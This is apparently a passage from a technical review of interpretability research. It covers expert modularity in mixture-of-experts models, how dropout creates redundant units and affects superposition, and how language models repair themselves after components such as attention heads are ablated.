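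EASY-EP, a better method for choosing experts, helped the standard model when many experts were kept, but the model's accuracy still fell sharply when few were kept. EMO did about equally well with either method. EMO's abilities therefore seem more concentrated in groups of experts, and the gap between the models is not only due to a poor choice of subset for the standard model. The standard model apparently also used global balancing, so balancing alone did not produce usable subsets.

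The researchers also grouped tokens by their routing probabilities. In the standard model, typical groups were prepositions, proper names and forms of "to be". In EMO, they were topics such as health, politics and film reviews. EMO's training rule makes this result likely because it forces tokens from the same document to share experts. The subsets' accuracy is stronger evidence of specialization, because a group of experts could receive all the health text and still be unable to process it alone.

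Training with the document rule from the start worked best, while applying it to a standard model late in training produced only some modularity. The researchers also trained a 32-expert subset further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the subset had by itself. All these results come from a model with modest accuracy, so it is uncertain whether similar subsets of a much stronger model would preserve its abilities.

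### Preset domains and mutual information

A designer could instead decide in advance what each expert should learn. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX, 2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) divide the training data into domains such as mathematics and code, train separate experts on them and merge the experts into one model. This gives each group of experts a known purpose and lets it work alone. But someone has to label the data, many documents fit more than one domain, and a new task may not fit any. According to *EMO*, preset domains also limit overall performance, although its main results do not include a direct comparison with BTX or FlexOlmo.

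In a small controlled comparison, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025, *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*) trained a network to reconstruct simple sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. With one expert assigned to each category, the reconstruction error was 16.6. When the network learned its own division of the sketches, the error was lowest with seven experts, at 15.7. The learned groups largely followed the categories but sometimes split or crossed them. The seven-expert version had two more experts than the labelled one, which may explain part of its advantage, and sketches are much simpler than language.

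ModuleFormer, an earlier attempt to get usable subsets of experts without labels, rewards high mutual information between tokens and experts. *EMO* reports an attempt to reproduce it that did no better than a standard MoE model and declined sharply when fewer than 40% of the experts remained. A likely reason is that mutual information can be high when each kind of word has its own expert. Every document would then still need experts for nouns, verbs and punctuation. EMO's rule applies to whole documents, so it directly discourages that arrangement.

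### Other copies of an ability

Even when a subset of experts can do a task alone, the experts outside it may be able to do the same task. For example, if two groups of 32 experts had both learned arithmetic, each could do arithmetic alone, even if the groups were as redundant as modules A and B in the invented ablation table.

EMO's training encourages the model to learn general skills in several places, as when expert A had to learn to process the comma. Randomly chosen subsets approached chance accuracy as they became smaller, so not every small group of experts has these abilities, but a second or third copy could still exist. Part of the ability may also be in the attention blocks and the shared expert, which every subset keeps.

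This distinction matters for the proposal to leave out experts associated with adult content in products for children, or to restrict access to experts with biomedical knowledge that could be misused. Testing the biomedical case would require removing those experts, keeping all the others and checking whether biomedical ability disappears. Further training might restore the ability even if it disappeared, and if it remained, other components might have compensated for the loss.

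## Dropout and redundant units

Some training methods encourage networks to develop several copies of the same ability. The best known is dropout, which keeps each unit with probability q for each training example and sets the activity of the others to zero. After training, all units stay active.

### Units without fixed partners

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) presents dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training data and does worse on new data. Dropout turns off a random half of the hidden units on each training example. Without dropout, units can co-adapt, meaning that a unit is useful only alongside several particular others, like the two experts whose outputs of 8 and 12 averaged to the correct 10. With dropout, a unit can't depend on particular others to correct its mistakes, because any of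 them may be turned off.

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) compared networks trained with and without dropout to reconstruct images of digits from 256 hidden units. Single units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout (q = 0.5), but nothing meaningful in the other, although both reconstructed new images about equally well. Activity was also sparser with dropout, and average activation was about 0.7 instead of 2.0. Dropout may therefore make units more selective, but the researchers judged the features by eye, and a unit that detects a stroke may not be the only one that does.

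### Why dropout rewards copies

Consider an output that adds up the activities xᵢ of several units with weights wᵢ. During training, dropout multiplies each term by rᵢ/q, where rᵢ is 1 if the unit stays active and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by q keeps the average output the same. Each factor rᵢ/q has a variance of (1 − q)/q, so dropout adds noise to the output:

Added variance = ((1 − q)/q) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

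With a squared-error loss, this variance adds directly to the loss. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same factor for linear regression, where dropout amounts to an L2 penalty that is heavier on weights from inputs with larger values. Like any L2 penalty, it favours many small weights over a few large ones.

If one unit carries a feature with weight w and q = 0.5, dropout adds a variance of w²x². If four identical units carry the feature instead, each with weight w/4, the added variance is 4 · (w/4)²x², a quarter as much. When w and x are both 1, the correct output is 1, but the single unit produces either 0 or 2. The four copies together produce exactly 1 in six of the 16 possible dropout patterns and miss it by more than 0.5 in two.

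### Copies and limited width

Three of the four copies take up units that could have carried other features. To see when a copy is worth a unit, suppose that each feature has its own output and that the features are independent and average zero. The network can also reduce the noise by shrinking an output. With k copies and the best amount of shrinking, the remaining error, as a share of the error from leaving the feature out, is

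(1 − q) / (1 − q + qk)

At q = 0.5, the fraction of the error that remains is 0.5 with one unit, 0.33 with two and 0.2 with four. The first unit removes half, and the second another sixth, of the original error. So if feature B is less than a third as important as feature A, a unit is better used as a second copy of A than as the only copy of B. In general, the threshold is (1 − q)/(1 + q).

| Share of units silenced | B loses its unit to a copy of A if its importance, relative to A's, is below |
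|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

In this simple case, equally important features each keep their own unit at any dropout rate if there are enough units. Copying a feature across several units displaces minor features first, and at low dropout rates it displaces only very minor ones.

A wider layer eases the conflict. Srivastava and colleagues recommend at least n/q units where an ordinary network would need n, which doubles the width at q = 0.5. In their tests on handwritten digits at q = 0.1, a network with three layers of 2,048 units had an error rate of 2.7%. Widening the first two layers to 2,560 units and the third to 5,120 reduced it to 1.7%.

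### Redundancy without mixed selectivity

Duplicating units makes a network redundant without giving any unit more than one meaning. Suppose that eight units carry two independent, equally variable features, x and y. Four units could carry x and four y, or four could carry (x + y)/√2 and four (x − y)/√2. For a linear output, dropout adds the same total variance to both codes, so it doesn't favour either. Ablation and selectivity measures, however, give different results for the two codes.

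| Measure | Four selective copies of each feature | Eight mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of each unit | Complete | None |
| Removing one unit | One feature loses a quarter of its signal | Both lose an eighth, and each picks up an eighth of the other |
| Removing four identical units | One feature disappears and the other is unharmed | Both lose half, and each picks up half of the other |

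Dropout should therefore reduce the harm from removing a single unit. It doesn't necessarily reduce the selectivity of units, the accuracy of a readout, or the harm from removing all copies of a feature at once. The effect of ablating a module depends on where the copies are. If all four copies of x are in one module, ablating that module still removes x and spares y.

Srivastava and colleagues call copying a poor solution and did not expect dropout to produce it, because repeating a message is an inefficient way to protect it from noise. A better code may need mixed units. Suppose that x and y are each +1 or −1 and that three units carry x, y and their product xy. If dropout drops any one of the three, later layers can recover its value by multiplying the other two. Copying would need four units to give both features the same protection. The xy unit is completely mixed, since it provides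 no information about either x or y unless another unit is also active. Multiplication is nonlinear, so the linear output above cannot use this code.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that noise discourages codes with one unit per feature. If each layer silences 20% of its units, a code without redundancy keeps about 33% of its capacity after five layers, while an ideal error-correcting code keeps 80%. In their experiments, stronger dropout concentrated a network's activity in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. But duplicate units and units that respond to several features can both produce this pattern, so the experiments don't show that dropout made the units less selective.

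### Ablation beyond the dropout rate

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks make only as many copies as dropout requires. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits while silencing 10, 20 or 30% of the units. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned random labels, which they could only memorize. The researchers then silenced more and more units in the trained networks.

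All the networks lost little training accuracy up to the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that rate, the networks trained on random labels soon began to fail, as they would if they had made only the minimum number of copies. The networks trained on true labels held up much better, and equally well at all three dropout rates, so their robustness beyond the training rate can't come mainly from copies made in response to dropout. They may have needed less of their capacity to learn the digits than the other networks needed to memorize random labels.

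The researchers measured how batch normalization affected selectivity, but not how dropout did. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activity using its values across a batch of examples. Convolutional networks trained with it had units that were much less class-selective but carried more information about the classes. Selectivity was also a poor guide to a unit's importance. Its correlation with the harm from removing the unit (ablation) was 0.095 in networks trained on digits and −0.428 in networks trained on small photographs. Redundancy could partly explain these correlations.

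*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) provides more direct evidence that dropout can reduce selectivity. When half of the channels in an image network's last convolutional layer were silenced during training, ablating a unit afterward caused a smaller loss of accuracy on the class it affected most. The paper infers that each unit held less information about particular classes, but copies of units alone would reduce this loss too. However, the units also matched human-interpretable concepts less well, which copies alone would not cause.

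### Dropout and clusters of connections

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* reports that dropout made networks' wiring more modular, though it notes that one might expect the opposite, because a unit is safer if it takes input from many others. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* repeats the comparison on fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Each network trained with either 50% dropout or none, and pruning then removed 90% of its weights. An algorithm divided the units of each network into ten clusters. The table gives the percentage of the average cluster's connection weight that leads outside it.

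| Images | Dropout | Trained network | Same weights, shuffled | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 71% | 74% | 98.4% |
| Digits | Yes | 67% | 74% | 97.9% |
| Clothing | No | 70% | 73% | 89.3% |
| Clothing | Yes | 65% | 73% | 86.9% |

Dropout made the networks more clusterable, and the comparison with shuffled weights shows that the distribution of weight sizes doesn't explain this. Redundant units may partly explain it, because units with the same function tend to connect to the same units. The effect is small, and about two thirds of the connection weight still crosses cluster boundaries. With two clusters instead of ten, no network was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions. Among larger image networks trained on small photographs, only those with both dropout and pruning were typically more clusterable than their shuffled versions. None of these tests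 measured what the clusters do, so they don't show that dropout made any cluster specialize.

### Fewer features in superposition

If copies use up units, a network with dropout should store fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this in small networks that learned three tasks at once. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. A sparse autoencoder extracted features from the activity, and the researchers calculated an effective number of features from each feature's share pᵢ of the total:

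F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6.

Dropout reduced F by up to 50%, most sharply in the narrowest networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies leave less room for different features. Their result agrees with *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which features compete for a total capacity limited by the number of units. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

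Two forum posts tested dropout in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. In *Superposition and Dropout*, networks with five features and two hidden units stored at most four of the features when trained with dropout, even when the features were rare. They stored them in pairs with opposite signs, and each pair lined up with one unit. Dropout also raised the reconstruction error. A network without dropout, trained only until it reached the same error, still had much more superposition, so worse learning alone doesn't explain the difference. However, when features were common and differed in importance, dropout seemed to encourage slightly more sharing.

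*dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output* reports that low dropout rates steered rare features away from the directions of single units, and only rates above about 50% aligned them with those directions. With common features, the effect was weak or absent. The post does not explain the reversal, but the result could help reconcile the other findings, since dropout may make units either more or less selective depending on its strength and the data. Image networks also have many layers, so their results need not match those of networks with a single hidden layer.

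### Noise and accidental sharing

*Incidental polysemanticity* explains how a unit can also come to represent several features by chance, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. At the start of training, random weights make one unit slightly more responsive to a given feature than the others are. If training favours sparse activity, this advantage grows until that unit alone represents the feature. If the same unit also started out as the most responsive to a second, unrelated feature, it can end up representing both.

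With n features and m units, any two features start with the same unit with probability 1/m, so the expected number of such pairs is

n(n − 1) / (2m)

With 100 features, about 50 pairs of features should start on the same unit if there are 100 units, and about five pairs if there are 1,000. In the toy network, a unit can keep both features of a pair only if it represents them with opposite signs, which should be true of about half the pairs. The experiments confirmed that the number of mixed units falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of units.

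Those experiments encouraged sparsity with an L1 penalty on activity, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the units' activity can have the same effect. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the mechanism is established in simplified settings and also appears in trained models. This makes it plausible that dropout produces some mixed units, but it isn't direct evidence, because dropout is only one form of noise. Each input to the toy network also contained exactly one feature, so sharing a unit caused none of the errors that arise when features occur together.

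### Dropping whole modules or experts

When dropout silences units independently, their errors partly cancel. If it silences a whole module, all the units in that module are silenced together, so four copies in one module add the same variance as a single unit, ((1 − q)/q) · w²x². Copies reduce this variance only when they are in different modules.

Module dropout discourages specialization much more directly than unit dropout does. Suppose two modules each recognize a different digit, and training silences each module independently 10% of the time. The network then loses any given digit 10% of the time. If both modules recognize both digits, it loses a digit only when both are silent, which happens 1% of the time. Each module needs enough capacity for both digits to provide this protection. With unit dropout, the network could keep all the redundant units for a digit inside one module, which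 would remain specialized.

In a mixture-of-experts model, randomly disabling an expert sends its tokens to the experts with the next-highest scores. Those experts then have to learn some of the same skills as the disabled expert, so this should make experts overlap. Balancing the load over small batches has a similar effect.

Silencing that depends on the input can have the opposite effect. For each image, Rossigneux and Haroun's competitive networks keep only the module that responds most strongly and silence the other three, so the others don't have to learn to replace it. EMO's document pools fall between these two cases. They keep the experts that suit a document, so experts may have to duplicate only the skills that every pool needs, such as basic grammar.

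### Dropout in current language models

Dropout mainly reduces overfitting, so its value depends on the amount of training data. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests on digits, the benefit first grew with the size of the training set and then declined. Developers typically train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves little opportunity for overfitting, and many now pretrain them without dropout. It is hard to tell how common this is, because developers may use dropout without mentioning it in their technical reports. Researchers still test dropout in pretraining smaller language models, including schedules that switch it off after the first 35% of training. It could become more useful again if developers run short of text and have to repeat it more often.

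A language model trained without dropout can still have redundant parts. Some models have backup attention heads, which take over when other heads are removed. In the Hydra effect, later layers compensate when an earlier layer is removed.

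## Self-repair after a component is removed

Self-repair became widely known through *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, chooses between two names to complete a sentence. For example, the right name to follow "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to" is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the other name's, and found an average gap of 3.56.

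Three heads in the later layers were mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. An ordinary ablation test would therefore have suggested that the three heads hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with the most influence on the output after the removal and called them backup heads. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like the three main heads, while the others had attended to the names in different ways.

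Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, which rewards a network for keeping copies of an ability.

### Direct and total effects

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They regard this as disproving the dropout hypothesis. The result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still strengthen the effect in models that use it.

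Their method compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with everything after it held fixed. The model calculates the scores from the final residual stream, which is a sum, so researchers can work out each layer's share separately. The total effect is the change in the score when the experimenter removes the layer and lets all the later layers respond. The difference between the two is the repair:

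Repair = direct effect − fall in the score

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. Later parts of the model have then made up for the other 1.5, or 75% of the head's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues removed each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts by replacing its output with the output it produced for other prompts. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the leading answer's lost score. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Feed-forward blocks near the end of the model, which had been lowering the leading answer's score, also lowered it less after a removal. The method is less informative about early layers, which have almost no direct effect because they work through the layers that follow.

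In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models processing ordinary text. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

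### Repair without a spare copy

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that don't require any redundancy. The first is rescaling. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else changes,

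New score = (S/S′) · (old score − direct effect)

For example, suppose the right answer's score is 15, the head contributes 2.0 and S/S′ is 1.05. Removing the head leaves 13, and multiplying by 1.05 gives 13.65, so the score falls by 1.35 instead of 2.0, even though no other component has changed its output.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M isolate the effect of normalization, because each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks work in parallel and only the normalization comes after these heads. Removing one still did less damage than its direct effect would predict. Across models, rescaling by the normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited the value for each token to between 0 and 100%. The method of removing the head also affects the amount of rescaling. For one head, the normalization's divisor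 fell on all of the tokens where the head contributed most when they set its output to zero, but on only 91% of them when they replaced its output with its output from other text.

In the second mechanism, removing the head also stops a later component from cancelling part of its output. Suppose the head adds 2.0 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.5. The formula counts the other 1.5 as repair, even though no component has taken over the head's work.

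A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. When one head in Llama-7B was removed, the neuron that compensated most, out of the 11,008 in the final layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, different neurons compensated in different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

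Some heads in GPT-2 small cancel part of the model's own output by lowering the correct name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Larger models and standing opposition

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these mechanisms separately on the two-name task, dividing the repair into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that had been lowering the correct name's score, changes in all other components, and rescaling. When they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 of the lost score. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

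They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 from each. The gap between the names grew by 0.05 in the smallest model, which has 410 million parameters, and shrank by 0.38 in the largest, which has 12 billion. This is partly because the suppressing heads had been subtracting 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to lift. Ablation may therefore understate a component's importance less in larger models, although this comparison covers only one task.

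Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the lifting of an opposition that was already there. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the judgement. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about the truth) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of these, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

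Contribution = a + gλ

In 52 cases g was negative, so the component supported the right answer more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate for single heads.

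The evidence doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues selected components associated with words such as "true" and "false", and tested mainly one task. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads their method could reach fitted the pattern. A straight line is also compatible with a real backup. At λ = 0 the main neurons provide no information about the truth, so a component that still supports the right answer must get information from somewhere else.

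### Why models have backups

Since self-repair can occur without dropout, researchers have proposed other causes. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally damage parts of a network, which would reward robustness much as dropout does, but they call this conjecture. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) suggests the training data as a cause. It reports that heads compensated for one another in models trained on hierarchically structured data, but not in models trained on data without that structure.

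Dropout may still contribute to self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the two-name task increased self-repair for one of the three main name-copying heads. The paper suggests that dropout and the strengthening of existing circuits created more backup heads, but did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation, which they consider speculative. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may leave a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing too, and a later head does the job. They note in support that the backup heads in GPT-2 small do copy names in other text. The backups would then have a use even in the intact model, and each head would specialize in copying names under somewhat different conditions.

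### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can provide part of the compensation by sending a blocked expert's tokens to other experts. If an experimenter instead sets the expert's output to zero, any compensation has to come from later components or from rescaling.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early layers tested, removing all seven raised the prediction loss only slightly, by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431. Later layers may have repaired the damage to early ones, but the early experts may also have contributed little, since removing one expert changed the residual stream about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first.

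An expert may also seem unimportant because the test inputs rarely use it. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert associated with time lowered the measured probability by 33.7% on relevant prompts. Blocking one associated with cardinal numbers had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected it for the test prompts. In the model studied in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), removing the 70 least useful experts, about 27% of the total, reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single important expert did.

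Removing a larger set of components chosen for their function leaves fewer components that could take over. Zhou and colleagues silenced the 10% of expert neurons that mattered most for code in each of six models. Scores on two programming tests fell to at most 0.40%, so the other 90% could not take over the task. Removing the same number of other neurons left scores within five points of the original, but this is a weak comparison because those neurons were chosen for their low general importance.

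Connection sparsity also seems to limit self-repair, at least on simple tasks. When Gao and colleagues froze a circuit in their weight-sparse models, the rest of the model could not compensate.

Developers can also train a model to put an ability where they can remove it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this by moving hazardous knowledge into newly added experts. In six comparisons after fine-tuning, removing these experts lowered scores in the target domain by 11 to 39 points and general scores by at most 3.4 points. As a control, the study also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen original experts. Removing the added experts shows what the rest of the model can still do, so it is closer to a test of necessity than EMO's finding that subsets of experts can work alone.

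### Telling the explanations apart

If removing a component has little effect, the component may have no role in the task, or another component may be able to replace it. Rescaling can also hide the loss, as can another component that stops cancelling the removed component's output. The table shows how further tests distinguish these cases, using an invented head that adds 2.0 to the right answer's score. It gives the change in that score. In the last column, the experimenter removes the head and freezes everything after it, including the normalization, at its original values.

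| Situation | Head removed | Other component removed | Both removed | Head removed, rest frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head has no role | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| A dormant backup adds 1.5 once the head is gone | −0.5 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Another component cancels 1.5 of the head's output | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Rescaling makes up for 1.5 | −0.5 | – | – | −2.0 |
| An active copy also adds 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |

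Freezing the rest of the model while removing a head distinguishes a head with no role from one whose removal the model compensates for. Removing both the head and the compensating component then distinguishes a backup from a cancellation. This does much more harm than removing the head alone if the component is a backup, but no more if it was cancelling the head's output. If freezing only the normalization restores the full effect of removing the head, the cause is rescaling.

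The last row shows why measuring scores is better than measuring accuracy. An active copy doesn't reduce the fall in the right answer's score, but that answer may still have the highest score, so accuracy can stay the same.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the main heads while freezing the backups at their original outputs shrank the gap between the names by a further 0.57. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the normalization was frozen, so rescaling was not the main cause of that increase.

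Joint removal requires knowing which components to remove, and Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every test of single components in the intact model. They therefore removed the main heads first and looked for heads whose removal then mattered more. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It was less reliable across 12 tests involving four mechanisms, where its ranking had an average correlation of 0.12 with the amount of repair each head provided.

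Freezing heads doesn't measure self-repair exactly, because it can evidently do more than prevent repair. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a direct effect of 0.89, and the gap between the names shrank by 0.48. When they also froze the backup and suppressing heads, the gap shrank by 1.77, about twice the direct effect they had removed. Direct effects can also miss a head that works by supplying information to other heads. *HydraHead* (2026) therefore measures each head's direct effect with later attention outputs frozen, then traces which earlier heads feed the important ones.

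These tests show how a network responds immediately, with its weights unchanged. Retraining after the removal shows whether the network can recover the ability by changing its weights. Recovery alone doesn't prove that there was a spare copy, because the network may have learned the task again from scratch. A useful control is a similar network that never had the ability, trained on the same examples. If the damaged network recovers much faster than the control learns, it probably kept some of the relevant knowledge or features. If both learn at the same rate, there is little evidence that anything useful remained. The ability can still return in that case, which matters to a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge permanently.
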